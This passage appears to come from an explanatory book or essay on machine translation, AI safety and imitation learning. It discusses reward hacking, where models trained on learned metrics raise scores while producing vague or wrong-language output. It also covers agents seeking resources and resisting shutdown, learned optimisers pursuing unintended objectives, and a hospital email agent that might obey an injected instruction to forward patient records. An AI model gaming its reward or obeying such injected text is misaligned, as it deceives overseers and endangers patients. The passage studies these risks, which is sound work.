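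More examples don't necessarily help. *Multi-Hypothesis Distillation* trained small "student" networks on translations produced by a larger "teacher" network. In most language pairs, students trained on several different translations of each sentence hallucinated less than students trained on only one. The exception was English to Bambara, a language of Mali. The teacher was particularly poor at Bambara, and students trained on ten of its translations per sentence hallucinated more than those trained on one.

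The newest figures come from better-resourced use. For *Hy-MT3*, Tencent took 5,000 samples of real translation work from ten subject areas and had two language models mark the errors. The share of samples with added or omitted material fell from 21.2% with Tencent's previous translation model to 5.5% with the new one, and the share with a mistranslation fell from 56.0% to 31.8%. These counts include small slips as well as inventions. The older model, for example, had translated the name Xia Yuyu as "summer rains" and added words of praise to an advertisement for a food supplement. Tencent developed the scoring method partly to guide its own models, so some of the improvement may be specific to that method, but the three-quarters fall in additions and omissions is too large to dismiss for that reason.

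### Guessing a person's gender

English "doctor" can refer to a man or a woman, but a Spanish translator has to choose between "el doctor" and "la doctora". The rest of the sentence often shows which is right. In "The doctor asked the nurse to help her in the operation", "her" shows that the doctor is a woman. In 2019, Gabriel Stanovsky, Noah Smith and Luke Zettlemoyer released WinoMT, a test made up of such sentences. *Uncertainty Quantification for Evaluating Machine Translation Bias* (2025) describes its core as minimal pairs of 1,584 sentences, in which a pronoun refers to someone whose job either fits the stereotype for the pronoun's gender or goes against it.

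In 2019 Google Translate chose the right gender in Spanish about 53% of the time. A system that ignored the pronouns and made every doctor a man and every nurse a woman would get about 50% on a balanced test. Stanovsky and colleagues then added "handsome" before the job titles of men and "pretty" before those of women. The pronouns already showed each person's gender, so the adjectives added no new information, but accuracy rose by about ten percentage points. The system evidently relied more on which words usually appear together than on whom the pronoun referred to.

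Plain accuracy can hide this, so *Gender Disambiguation in Machine Translation* (2026) uses a stricter measure. It changes the gender cue in a sentence, such as "his" to "her", and counts the translation as accurate only if the system follows the change. The system that makes every doctor a man gets one sentence right in each pair, so its ordinary accuracy is 50%, but it scores zero on the stricter measure. The study applies this measure to language models, and its examples include English sentences about a housekeeper where the Italian output defaults to the feminine "la governante". In the 2025 translation competition, Kocmi and colleagues listed gender choice and agreement among the errors the best systems still made in some language pairs, although newer language models had improved noticeably on inclusive language.

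Sometimes the original doesn't include information that the translation needs. Basque has no grammatical gender, so a Basque sentence about a doctor may fit either a man or a woman. Suppose that in 70% of the training examples for such sentences, the translator wrote the masculine form. The training loss is lowest when the network gives the masculine form a probability of 0.7, which matches the examples. But a program that always outputs the more probable form will write the masculine every time, so a 70% majority in the examples becomes 100% in the translations. As with the empty output, the probabilities may be reasonable, and the problem comes from always choosing the most probable output.

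*Gender Bias in MT for a Genderless Language* (2026) offers a way to measure this with a Basque version of the test in which both genders are plausible. It compares the genders that systems choose with official employment statistics for each job, which can show whether a system exaggerates the imbalance in the real workforce. Even a system that matched the statistics exactly would be guessing the gender of the particular doctor in the sentence, whereas a careful human translator might ask the client or rephrase to avoid the choice.

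### When the reference is worse

The human translations used as the standard so far contain mistakes and omissions, and a network that learns by copying them has to copy those too. If the reference translation omits a clause, the loss penalises the network for including it.

*Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Xu, Sharaf and colleagues, 2024) examines how often this matters. It compares the reference translations in FLORES-200, a well-regarded collection of professional translations, with the output of GPT-4 and of ALMA, a much smaller translation model. The comparison used 2,009 sentences per language, with German, Czech, Icelandic, Chinese and Russian each paired with English. Two automatic scorers, KIWI-XXL and XCOMET, rated both the references and the models' translations. Both scorers are large networks that use the source and the translation, without a reference, to estimate how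 highly people would rate the translation.

| Outputs that scored above the reference | KIWI-XXL | XCOMET |
|---|---|---|
| ALMA, into English | 73% | 60% |
| GPT-4, into English | 79% | 54% |
| ALMA, from English | 42% | 35% |
| GPT-4, from English | 49% | 38% |

The figures for translation into English are weaker evidence than they look. The sentences in FLORES-200 came from English-language sites such as Wikinews, and translators put them into the other languages. For Chinese to English, the Chinese "source" is therefore a translation of the English "reference".

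Xu and colleagues give "It is Martelly's fifth CEP in four years" as an example of a flawed reference, because it leaves out information that is in the Chinese. The CEP is Haiti's electoral council, and Michel Martelly was Haiti's president, so the sentence is about the fifth council under his presidency. The Chinese version mistranslates this as Martelly being selected for the council for the fifth time, and ALMA and GPT-4 carried that mistake into English. A scorer that compares only the Chinese with the English would rate their versions above the original English sentence, even though the original was correct.

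Translation from English is the fairer test, because there the references really are translations. Between 35% and 49% of the outputs still scored higher than the references. This fits the results of the 2025 competition, where human judges often ranked professional translations below the best systems. But automatic scorers can misjudge a good reference. Kocmi and colleagues used two language models to check the 2025 references. One of them, which its developers had not optimised for Icelandic, scored the Icelandic references 15 points lower than the other did. Human judges put these translations alone in first place.

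### Learning from comparisons

If the reference isn't always the best available translation, a model could be trained to copy the best one instead. Xu and colleagues tried this by fine-tuning ALMA to imitate whichever of three candidates for each sentence (the reference, GPT-4's output or ALMA's output) the two scorers rated highest on average. It hardly helped. ALMA's average KIWI-XXL score fell from 82.7 to 82.4 for translation from English and rose from 81.5 to 82.0 for translation into English.

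Their own method also uses the candidate with the lowest score. Training raises the probability of the better translation relative to the worse one, with this loss:

loss = −ln σ(0.1 × [ln π(better) − ln π(worse)]) − ln π(better)

Here π is the probability the model gives to a whole translation, and σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). Suppose log π is −20 for the better translation and −18 for the worse one. The difference is −2, which is multiplied by 0.1 to give σ(−0.2), or about 0.45, and the first part of the loss is about 0.80. If training changes the logarithms to −18 and −30, the difference becomes 12, σ(1.2) is about 0.77, and the first part falls to about 0.26. Behaviour cloning alone would reward only the improvement from −20 to −18. The second part of the loss is behaviour cloning of the better translation. Xu and colleagues got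 worse results when they removed either part.

This training used about 22,000 comparisons and adjusted only 0.1% as many parameters as the model contains. It raised ALMA's KIWI-XXL score for translation from English to 85.7, compared with 83.8 for GPT-4. The worse translation in each comparison still had to be good. When Xu and colleagues instead made the worse translations by deleting and swapping words in the better ones, the score reached only 83.1. Presumably a model that already translates well learns little from being steered away from scrambled sentences, and more from being steered away from a fluent translation that drops a detail.

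The scorers that chose the training examples also graded the result, so the gain could have come from fitting their biases. Xu and colleagues checked for this. Training on one scorer's choices also raised the other's scores, and the model trained on their combined choices did better on BLEURT, a scorer from a different family. They also argued that scorer bias couldn't explain the gain if simply training the model to copy the preferred translations hadn't raised the scores much. That argument is weak, since a method that pushes the model harder towards translations that score highly would also pick up more of the scorers' biases.

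The human test is better evidence that the translations improved, though it covered only Chinese-to-English translation. Four bilingual speakers rated 400 pairs of translations from 0 to 6, without knowing which model had produced which. The average rose from 4.86 to 5.16 with the new model. Its translation was better in 37.5% of pairs, worse in 22.2%, and tied in the rest.

### Higher scores without better translations

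Developers brought quality scores into training because the word-by-word loss penalises synonyms, whereas a score can judge the whole translation. *RIVAL* (2025) traces attempts to train translators on BLEU back to 2016. Learned scorers such as COMET, a network trained on human quality ratings, seemed a better target because they recognise paraphrases. But a developer who uses a score to improve a system can no longer rely on that score to measure the improvement.

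Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025), in *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, call this metric interference. In their main experiment, a translation model produced 20 candidates for each sentence, and a program used a score to compare each candidate with the others and keep the one that agreed with them best. They then graded the results with several scores. These are some of the figures for English to Chinese:

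| How the program chose the output | COMET | BLEURT | BLEU | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable word at each step | 87.2 | 72.9 | 44.5 | 43.2 |
| Best of 20 by COMET | 88.4 | 72.6 | 40.2 | 39.8 |
| Best of 20 by BLEURT | 87.1 | 74.3 | 39.1 | 38.9 |

When the program used one learned score to choose translations, that score rose and the other fell slightly. BLEU and chrF, which count shared words and shared strings of characters, dropped by about four points. That drop alone doesn't prove the translations got worse, because a good paraphrase also shares fewer words with the reference. But Pombal and colleagues found the same distortion when they compared COMET with human ratings. In the 2024 round of the translation competition, a system that chose its outputs with COMET ranked first in all 11 language pairs by automatic scores, but not according to the human judges. A year later,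 Tencent's Shy-hunyuan-MT also ranked lower with human judges than by automatic scores.

Developers often try to avoid the problem by grading with a different score from the one they optimised. Pombal and colleagues found that this didn't help much, because learned scorers have similar designs and training data and so tend to make the same mistakes. When they ranked the 2024 systems against the one tuned on COMET, two other leading scorers agreed with the human ranking no better than COMET did. They propose a correction that uses systems that never used COMET to learn how its scores relate to other scores, then predicts what COMET would have given the tuned system without the interference. In the main test, corrected and uncorrected COMET both had an agreement of 0.828 with the human ranking, on a scale up to 1. Among the strongest systems, the corrected version did slightly better, at 0.685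 against 0.678.

Choosing from 20 candidates limits the damage, since the model would have produced each of them anyway. Reinforcement learning changes the model itself, so it can produce outputs that no translator and no earlier version of the model would have written. *Translation with Thought* (2026) reports that when learned semantic scores were the only measure of quality in the reward, those scores rose while BLEU fell rapidly. The model had begun to write vague paraphrases or copy words from the source. In *MO-GRPO* (2025), a Llama model was trained on a reward that combined two scores for English-to-Chinese translation. It raised one at the expense of the other and often produced text that wasn't Chinese at all.

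Most of the repairs add back what the score left out. *Translation with Thought* mixed BLEU into the reward, which stabilised training. *MO-GRPO* proposed a way to balance the two scores, and also tried heavily penalising any output that a language detector did not recognise as Chinese. *Mending the Holes* (2026) trains on source texts that have no human translation, and its reward combines a quality score with checks on the language and on which words correspond. The last check brings back the word correspondences that IBM's system estimated around 1990. Each addition closes a loophole that somebody has noticed, just as people added exceptions to the early spam filters.

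Newer judges are better, and some older ones now perform poorly. On the 2026 competition's test of automatic evaluators, whose results *Hy-MT3* reproduces, the best language-model judges had an average agreement with human ratings of about 0.83. The version of XCOMET that Xu and colleagues had used to choose their training examples reached 0.68, and an early relative of their other scorer reached 0.58. Both were below chrF, which has a reference to compare with but only counts overlapping characters, at 0.75. This may be partly because developers have spent years tuning systems on learned scores of this family, but the results don't establish that.

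Developers are using the newer judges to choose translations. For the 2026 competition, Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026), in *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task*, used a language model to produce a series of candidates and language models to compare them in pairs, then kept the candidate with the most wins. On the 2025 test this did clearly better than scoring each candidate separately. However, any consistent bias in the judge would still affect which translations are chosen. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* raises the possibility that a judge without a reference translation is more lenient towards translations that stay close to the structure of the source, and marks down the freer choices of someone translating from scratch. A system that learned from such a judge would get higher scores as its translations became more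 literal.

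## The argument that a superhuman translator would be safe

Some people worry less about a translator that makes mistakes, such as dropping a clause or guessing a doctor's gender, than about a system that does its job extremely well. To translate better than any person, a system would need to know a great deal about chemistry, law and human motives, and it might use that knowledge for something other than translating. The usual version of this fear concerns an agent, a system that chooses its actions to bring about some state of the world. Almost any such goal is easier to reach with more money and computing power, and harder to reach once someone has switched the system off. A capable agent would therefore have reasons to gain resources and resist interference.

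Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, used translation as a counterexample. Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, expected advanced AI to take the form of a growing range of services, and argued that a service could be superhuman without being an agent of this kind. The argument about translation has five steps:

1. Translation turns one text into another. Each job is bounded and episodic, which means that it ends when the output is complete.
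2. Better translation needs broader knowledge. Training on more text could improve it, and so could a deep knowledge of psychology, history or engineering.
3. Developers want translations that are both good and cheap. Training a system for both would make it use its computation only to apply what it knows to the text in hand.
4. Nothing in this job calls for a goal about the future state of the world, so there is little to gain from modelling the system as an agent that has one.
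5. Even superhuman knowledge of the world therefore need not lead to strategic behaviour.

Drexler says only that knowledge doesn't produce strategic behaviour by itself, and warns that similar understanding could bring "enormous risks" if autonomous corporations used it to maximise profit without limits. Drexler also notes that these systems stayed on task without a formal definition of translation, because the training data, the loss and the limits on computing power defined the task implicitly. Alexander (2019), in *Book Review*, pictures a superhuman Google Translate that handles hundreds of languages and complicated multilingual puns, but has no wish to take over the world or even to get better at translating.

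### Where the job ends

The first step of the argument is true of a translator trained only on recorded translations, because nothing that happens after it finishes a translation can change the loss. The translation may still affect the world, for example by angering a diplomat who reads it, but training does not reward or penalize the system for those effects.

A company could easily change this by training its translator on whether customers went on to close their deals. Softening an insult would then raise the score, and inventing a compliment might too. The input and output would still be text, but the training would reward effects on people. Drexler makes a similar distinction for systems that give advice. If developers train an adviser to produce results, they also train it to get its advice accepted, which favours manipulation. They can avoid this by scoring the advice on the results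 it would produce if the client followed it. Drexler still expected competition to favour manipulative systems in some markets.

The third step, about efficiency, needs more care. Suppose developers score a translator on quality out of 100, minus one point for each unit of computation. A system that reaches a quality of 90 with 10 units scores 80. If it used 2 more units to plan how to obtain extra computers, its score would fall to 78 with no gain in quality, so training would remove the planning. But if it used those 2 units to work out what the writer of a letter was trying to achieve, and quality rose to 93, it would score 81. Pressure for efficiency removes only computation that adds less to quality than it subtracts from the score, and reasoning about people's plans may well add more than it subtracts when translating a contract or a novel.

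The pressure is also weaker in practice than the argument assumes. A standard transformer performs about the same amount of computation for each word it produces, whether or not all of it is useful. Developers will also pay for more computation when it helps. For example, the DeepSeek model that led Tencent's 2026 comparison reasoned before it translated.

### Networks that learn to search

Training can produce a system that itself optimises. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, call a system an optimiser if it searches internally through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but isn't an optimiser, because its designer did the searching. Most trained networks may resemble the bottle cap. But if searching helps with the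 task, training may produce a network that searches, which Hubinger and colleagues call a mesa-optimiser. Its objective is whatever happened to work in training, which may not be the one the developers used to train it.

They give a simple model of when this is likely. Let P be the total effort that goes into training, N the number of different situations the system must handle, and x the amount of searching the trained system does in each situation. Let f(x) be the training effort it takes to build a system that can search that much. The rest of the training effort goes into preparing ready-made responses, and has to cover all N situations. The total effort that benefits each situation is

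(P − f(x))/N + x

Suppose P is 1,000 and each unit of search takes the place of 100 units of training, so x can be at most 10. With 10 situations, putting everything into ready-made responses gives each situation 1,000/10 = 100 units, while putting everything into search gives each one 10. With 1,000 situations, ready-made responses give each one a single unit, and search still gives 10. In this example, search gives more per situation once there are more than 100 situations.

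A translator has to handle new sentences all the time, which suggests that N is large. However, in the model, every situation needs a completely different solution, whereas sentences share their grammar and most of their vocabulary. Hubinger and colleagues describe their model as a toy model with many questionable simplifications.

They also expect two common training pressures to have opposite effects on learned search. A penalty on computing time should discourage it, which supports Drexler's third step. A preference for compact programs should encourage it, because a short program that can solve any maze may take less space than a list of every turn in one long maze. They suggest that developers could make learned optimisers less likely by building many narrow services, much as Drexler proposed. But a translator for unrestricted text is narrow only in its output, because translation can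 require almost any fact about the world, as Bar-Hillel's toy box example showed.

Whether search is dangerous depends on what its objective is about. Translation systems use beam search, and the worst result of searching more thoroughly was an empty translation. A system has no use for extra money or computers if its objective concerns the next sentence, but it might if its objective concerns the world next year.

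### Imitating people who plan

A translation model learns from the work of human writers and translators. In *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* (2019), David Krueger argued that imitating people could be risky. A flexible model that learns to imitate human decisions should end up with a good approximation of the process behind them, which involves planning. Because the approximation won't be exact, the model might plan towards something other than what the human wanted, and such a system could seek resources and be dangerous.

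Krueger gives the example of an imitator that learns from a person who plans only a limited way ahead, or whose goal has an upper limit, but learns the planning without the limit. A translator, for instance, might spend at most 20 minutes looking up a difficult term before leaving a note for the client. If every term in the record was found within 20 minutes, a system that searched for up to 20 minutes and one that searched until it succeeded would match the record equally well. They would differ on a term that has no translation, because the second system would never stop searching.

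Krueger was unsure how much this mattered, for three reasons. Small errors in imitation may be harmless. Developers may be able to choose models that cannot plan. People may also act on information that the imitator lacks, and what it learns could then look very different from their planning. The objection is weaker for translation than for other jobs, because a translator does little long-term planning when choosing the next word of a German sentence. However, a system that predicts the words of a general or a swindler may need to represent what that person is planning.

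There is now good evidence that neural networks can learn to search by imitation. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) proves that ordinary training on suitably chosen worked examples can produce a transformer that searches through a set of connected points. In the proof's construction, a transformer with k layers can look 1 + 2^(k−3) steps ahead, which is 9 steps for six layers and 129 for ten. The same paper mentions Searchformer, a transformer that researchers trained to imitate a standard route-finding algorithm and then improved beyond it. These results support the first step of Krueger's argument but not the last, because the searches had a clear end point and resources outside the problem would not have helped.

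Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, reply to six arguments that a very advanced imitator of humans could cause human extinction, including Krueger's. They argue that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, so a model that did so would be imitating humans very poorly, and training pushes towards good imitation. They restate Krueger's worry as the claim that "achieve this goal in the best possible way" is a simpler description of behaviour than "achieve it as a human would". They answer that the model has to fit the whole record of behaviour, which shows that people don't plan in the best possible way. A model that acted like a human in most situations but planned perfectly in a few would be more complicated than one that always acted like a human.

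This is a good answer to the restated argument, but Krueger's own example is harder to dismiss. If the record includes days when the translator gave up after 20 minutes, a good learner will pick up that limit. If it doesn't, learning the limit does not lower the loss, and the outcome depends on what else the model has learned about people. A model trained on a large amount of human writing has a better chance of learning the limit than one trained on a single translator's work, because its data includes many people giving up on many things.

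Cohen and Hutter also argue that a system that imitates a person's reasoning may well contain a part that works out plans, but that working out a plan isn't the same as carrying it out. If a character in a novel plans a robbery, the translator has to understand the plan and then write it down in German. Something would still have to connect the plan to actions in the real world.

### Asking when the models disagree

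*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) goes further and proves a limit on the harm an imitator can do. Its imitator keeps many possible models of the demonstrator and gives each a weight that rises when the model predicts the demonstrator's actions well. For each action, the imitator finds the lowest probability given by any model with enough weight, and takes the action with that probability. With the remaining probability, it asks the demonstrator what to do.

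Suppose the imitator is choosing a translation for the French "parc", and takes three models seriously.

| Model of the human translator | "playpen" | "park" |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Second | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Third | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Lowest probability | 0.6 | 0.1 |

The imitator writes "playpen" with probability 0.6, writes "park" with probability 0.1, and asks the human with probability 0.3. If the first model is correct, the human will answer "playpen" 70% of the time, so the total probability of "playpen" is 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.81, compared with 0.7 for the human working alone.

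Because of this arithmetic, the imitator never chooses an action by itself more often than the human would, as long as the correct model is among those taken seriously. Asking the human adds a little to an action's probability, so the total is at most (1 + q) times the human's, where q is the probability of asking. An action the human would never take has a probability of zero, even if the other models give it a high probability. But the factors of (1 + q) multiply over many decisions. With a 10% chance of asking at each of 100 decisions, a bad sequence of actions could in the worst case become almost 14,000 times as likely as it would be with the human in charge. The guarantee therefore also depends on the imitator asking less and less often, and Cohen and colleagues prove that it does.

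They tested the method on an invented travel agency with three fussy clients. For each restaurant request, an employee decides on four features, such as whether the restaurant should have a Michelin star. The imitator started with about half a million possible models of the employee. In 20 runs of 32,768 steps, it asked for help about 487 times per run, and no client left. Clients made requests at three-eighths of the steps, so the imitator needed help with roughly 4% of requests.

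The proven limits are far weaker than this performance. The theorem on asking limits the sum of q³ over all steps to

A × (24/w + 12) / α³

Here A is the number of actions, w is the correct model's starting weight, and α sets how much weight a model needs to be taken into account. The travel agency has 17 actions and an α of 10⁻¹⁴. If all the models start with equal weight, the limit is about 2 × 10⁵⁰. The sum over 32,768 steps can't exceed 32,768 anyway, so the theorem adds no information about a run of this length. The theorem on bad events contains the same number, and with these settings it gives a useful limit only for events so unlikely that the human would practically never cause them. Cohen and colleagues thought better limits might be possible.

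The proof also needs strong assumptions. One of the imitator's models must match the demonstrator exactly, which the paper describes as unrealistic in many settings. The designers have to set α well below the correct model's starting weight without knowing what that weight is. The demonstrator must be available to answer questions indefinitely. The limit on bad events also requires the world to respond to an action in the same way whether the human or the imitator chose it.

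Cohen presented the result in *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* as a way to limit what a learned optimiser could accomplish. If one model imitates the human faithfully until it has a chance to do harm, its prediction will differ from the correct model's at that moment, and the disagreement will trigger a request for help. In the discussion that followed, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano described a difficult case with a thousand bad models, each of which behaves perfectly except at a different decision. At each of those thousand decisions, some plausible model disagrees with the rest, so the imitator needs help every time. Cohen replied that this was unrealistic, because most wrong models would make mistakes early and their weight would fall quickly.

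Vanessa Kosoy, another researcher, then sketched a method that would need fewer questions if the harmful models' combined starting weight wasn't too many times the correct model's. Christiano thought there was a significant chance that this ratio was at least 2¹⁰⁰, and nobody in the discussion had a way to measure it. He also noted that efficient systems would probably run one model most of the time instead of many. Today's translation systems generally do, so they have no second model whose disagreement could stop them.

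The guarantee has another limit that matters for Drexler's argument. It compares the imitator with its demonstrator, and no demonstrator translates as well as a superhuman translator. Imitation can still improve on people in some ways, by combining the knowledge of thousands of translators and smoothing out their slips, much as the early flight autopilots flew more smoothly than their pilots. To go well beyond the best human translations, developers need another way to judge which outputs are better, and they are then relying on a score.

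### When nobody can check the translation

Christiano has also described a translation problem in which there are no examples to imitate. Suppose we have plenty of text in English and in an alien language, Klingon, but no translations between them and no one who speaks both. Developers train a language model on both until it is fluent in each. In some sense, it has then learned what many Klingon sentences mean. They want it to translate these sentences as well as it can and to explain any uncertainty, for instance that a word seems to mean a small, frog-like animal.

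Behaviour cloning can't teach a model to translate from Klingon, because nobody has recorded such a translation. Asking people to rate the model's answers fails too, since an English speaker who sees two explanations of a Klingon sentence can't tell which is better. Two models could instead argue in front of a human judge. One might claim that "qapla" means "great success" and the other that it means "minor success". The evidence consists of many small hints spread across many passages, and the judge would have to understand each passage before counting it as evidence.

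Researchers have developed ways to train translators without paired texts. Christiano found these methods impressive but saw no reason to think that they use everything a model has learned. They also don't explain what the model is unsure about. His own proposal, which he called a vague hope, is to train a second model as a helper. A person who knows no Klingon tries to predict the next word of a Klingon text, using the helper's explanations of the phrases so far. The helper is rewarded when the person predicts well, and the person later uses the same helper to judge translations. But the helper could earn its reward by naming the next word, or by giving a false explanation that happens to lead to the right guess.

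Drexler's third step assumes that developers can train a system for translation quality. In the Klingon case they can't measure quality, so they may get a translator trained for something else, such as explanations that sound convincing. Knowing the languages wouldn't by itself make the system scheme, but it wouldn't make it translate faithfully either. Its job would still be bounded, and it might have no ambitions, but a confident mistranslation of a peace offer could do great damage.

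More ordinary versions of the Klingon problem already exist. A doctor who can't read Dinka can't tell if a translation of a patient's words is made up, and Tencent's annotators could hardly tell which of two good Chinese translations was better. When the language is known, developers can at least pay a bilingual expert to check a sample. The problem would become more serious with business plans or scientific theories that depend on patterns no person has noticed.

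### When the translator is a general model

Drexler reassessed the argument in 2023. He had imagined specialised systems for specialised services, but a single language model could now translate, summarise documents and write code. He thought his broader picture still held, because developers could adapt a general model to a particular job with fine-tuning and instructions, and its knowledge didn't give it goals. But he conceded that a model trained on human writing can readily play a character with goals, including one that proposes to conquer the world, if someone prompts it that way. General agents also seemed easier to build than he had thought, and he now considered their development likely, although he still saw little need for them.

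Alexander asked in 2019 why there wouldn't be pressure to build agents if they were more effective than services. Developers have since given general models tools and trained them to carry out long tasks, and the same models now lead the translation rankings. The third step of the argument therefore no longer holds. A system trained only to translate would keep an ability to plan only if planning improved its translations, but a general model can acquire that ability from its other training and still have it when it translates.

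*The best way to align an LLM* describes the usual training as starting from a simulation of human behaviour that is already agentic, then applying reinforcement learning with no guarantee about the resulting aim. Developers often penalise the model for moving too far from the original imitator. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) argue from theory that this penalty may not restrain a very capable system. The models they studied were too weak to show the predicted failure in full, but an experiment with a language model gave some evidence that it could matter in practice. They propose replacing the principle in the title with a stricter one, "Don't do anything I mightn't do".

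The first step of the argument still holds as a fact about how people use the model. In a later essay, *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Drexler calls intelligence "a resource, not an entity", and proposes steering it through structured workflows in which no autonomous agent pursues its own agenda. A hospital can do this for translation by giving the model one letter, taking back only the text, and allowing it no internet access, tools or memory of earlier letters. Any plan the model formed would then have to work through the words of a single translation.

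If the hospital instead lets the same model read its email, translate what arrives and send replies, the model can act as well as translate. If an email in a foreign language contains an instruction to forward all patient records, the model should only translate the instruction, but with access to the email system it might also carry it out.

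## Learning to steer from recorded driving: how small errors grow

Each mistake in driving affects what comes next, unlike mistakes in translating separate letters. Engineers who trained vehicles on examples in the late 1980s soon found that showing them good driving wasn't enough, because good drivers hardly ever demonstrate how to recover from a mistake.

### A van that learned to follow the road

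Pomerleau's *ALVINN* (Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network) describes a small neural network that steered a converted Chevrolet van at Carnegie Mellon University. The network received a 30-by-32-pixel camera picture, an 8-by-32 grid of laser distance readings, and one number for whether the road had been lighter or darker than its surroundings in the previous picture. These 1,217 numbers fed into 29 intermediate units, which fed into 45 steering units. Each steering unit stood for a different curve, from sharp left to sharp right, and the van followed the curve whose unit had the highest value.

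Pomerleau first trained ALVINN on 1,200 artificial road scenes drawn by a program, rather than on recordings of a driver, because collecting pictures of enough roads in enough kinds of light was impractical. The correct answer for each scene was the curve that would bring the van to the centre of the road seven metres ahead. After 40 passes through the set, the network came within two units of the correct answer on about 90% of new artificial scenes. It then drove the real van along a 400-metre path through a wooded part of the campus at half a metre per second. A hand-programmed system had driven the same course about as accurately at twice the speed, but had taken many months to program and tune. ALVINN's training took half an hour once the scene generator existed.

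A network trained on artificial scenes of gentle bends did poorly on a sharp one, and drawing convincing pictures of busier roads would have been very difficult. Pomerleau therefore switched to real driving in *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*. While a person drove the van, a program trained a smaller version of the network to predict the person's steering from the camera picture. This was behaviour cloning, and its obvious weakness was that the recording never showed what to do when the van had drifted towards the edge, because the person kept to the middle of the road.

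Pomerleau made the missing examples from the ones he had. The program shifted each picture sideways, seven times to the left and seven times to the right in steps of 25 centimetres, so that the van appeared to be up to 1.75 metres out of place. It moved the pixels at the bottom of the picture more than those at the top, because nearby objects shift more when the viewer moves. It then paired each of the 14 new pictures with the person's steering direction, adjusted to bring the van back into place.

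A second problem was that long straight stretches produced many nearly identical pictures, from which the network would learn to steer straight ahead and forget how to take a bend. To prevent this, the program trained the network on a pool of 200 pictures. Each time 15 new ones arrived, they replaced the ten that the network already handled best and five others chosen at random. The random replacements kept the pool from filling up with moments when the person had briefly steered the wrong way. After about five minutes of training at four miles per hour, the network could drive on parts of the road it hadn't been trained on, at up to 20 miles per hour, the van's top speed.

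The recovery examples came from geometry that Pomerleau had written into the program, not from the driver. The geometry could produce examples of a van in the wrong place on an empty road, but not other kinds of missing examples. A typical four-minute training run included few if any passing cars, and *Progress in Neural Network-based Vision for Autonomous Robot Driving* reports that the network could drive erratically when one appeared.

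### Why the errors add up

Imagine a road so narrow that one wrong decision puts the car in a ditch, where every later decision is wrong too. The car makes T decisions in a run, a number that researchers call the horizon. As long as the car is on the road, each decision has a probability e of being wrong. By step t the car has had t chances to leave the road, so for a small e the probability that it is already in the ditch is about e × t. Adding up these probabilities gives the expected number of wrong decisions:

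e × 1 + e × 2 + … + e × T = e × T(T + 1)/2 ≈ eT²/2

With e = 0.001 and T = 100, this comes to about 5. If a mistake had no effect on later steps, the expected number of mistakes would be e × T, or 0.1. This growth of small mistakes into large ones is called compounding error, and it gets worse on longer runs.

| Decisions in a run | Wrong decisions if errors are independent | Wrong decisions if one error spoils the rest | The approximation eT²/2 |
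|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.055 | 0.05 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 4.9 | 5 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 368 | 500 |

The approximation is too high for 1,000 decisions because it includes chances to leave the road after the car has already left it. At ten decisions a second, 1,000 decisions take 100 seconds.

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the extra loss from cloning can grow with the square of the horizon. Their limit is eT², twice the figure in the example, because e is an average over the run and the mistakes could all come at the first decision. Then 10% of runs would go wrong there and lose all 100 steps, for an expected loss of 10 steps per run. Some tasks reach this limit, as Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011) point out in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, so no proof could lower it for every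 task with a given e.

### Asking the driver about the machine's mistakes

Pomerleau could calculate how a driver would steer from each displaced position. For most tasks nobody can do that calculation, but a person can often say what to do. The method that Ross and colleagues proposed in 2011, called DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), collects those answers:

1. An expert does the task, and a program trains a first policy on the recording.
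2. The policy does the task by itself, and the program records the situations it reaches, including ones that the expert would have avoided.
3. The expert gives the correct action for each of those situations.
4. The program adds these pairs to all the earlier ones and trains a new policy on the whole collection.
5. The program repeats steps 2 to 4, and the developers keep the policy that performs best in tests.

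In the early rounds, the expert can also make some of the decisions during the policy's runs. Otherwise, a poor policy may spend a whole run in situations that a better one would never reach.

The extra cost of the resulting policy is at most about u × T × e, where e is the policy's error rate in the situations it reaches and u is the most that one wrong action can cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If an expert can always undo a mistake within about five steps, u is about 5, and the cost in the example is 5 × 100 × 0.001 = 0.5. The cost then grows in proportion to the horizon instead of its square. DAgger helps only with mistakes that someone can recover from. On the narrow road, even an expert can't get the car out of the ditch, so u is 100 and the cost is 10 again.

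The guarantee also requires at least one available policy to fit the whole collection well. A policy too simple to handle both the middle of the road and the verge will have a high e however many answers the expert gives. The number of rounds must grow roughly in proportion to u × T. Finally, the proof requires a loss with a single lowest point or a training method with similar properties, and neural networks generally don't meet this condition.

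Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on Super Tux Kart, a racing game, using a track that floats in space so that the kart can fall off at any point. Policies trained only on a person's laps didn't improve with more laps, because the laps were too similar. DAgger added one lap of new data in each round, and its policy almost never fell off after five rounds and never fell off after 15.

Another test of DAgger used a version of Super Mario Bros., where the expert was a planning program that always jumped well before it reached an obstacle. The cloned policy therefore had no examples of Mario standing right against an obstacle, and he often got stuck there. DAgger's early policies got stuck too, but the expert then supplied the right action for that position, and later policies learned to jump free.

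A third test, on reading handwritten words one letter at a time, showed a much smaller effect. Each guess could use the previous letter as a clue. The program reached 83.6% accuracy when trained with the correct previous letter, and 85.5% with DAgger, which trained it on its own guesses. Most of the input was the picture of the letter being read, which an earlier mistake couldn't change. Similarly, a translator's earlier mistakes can't change a fixed source text.

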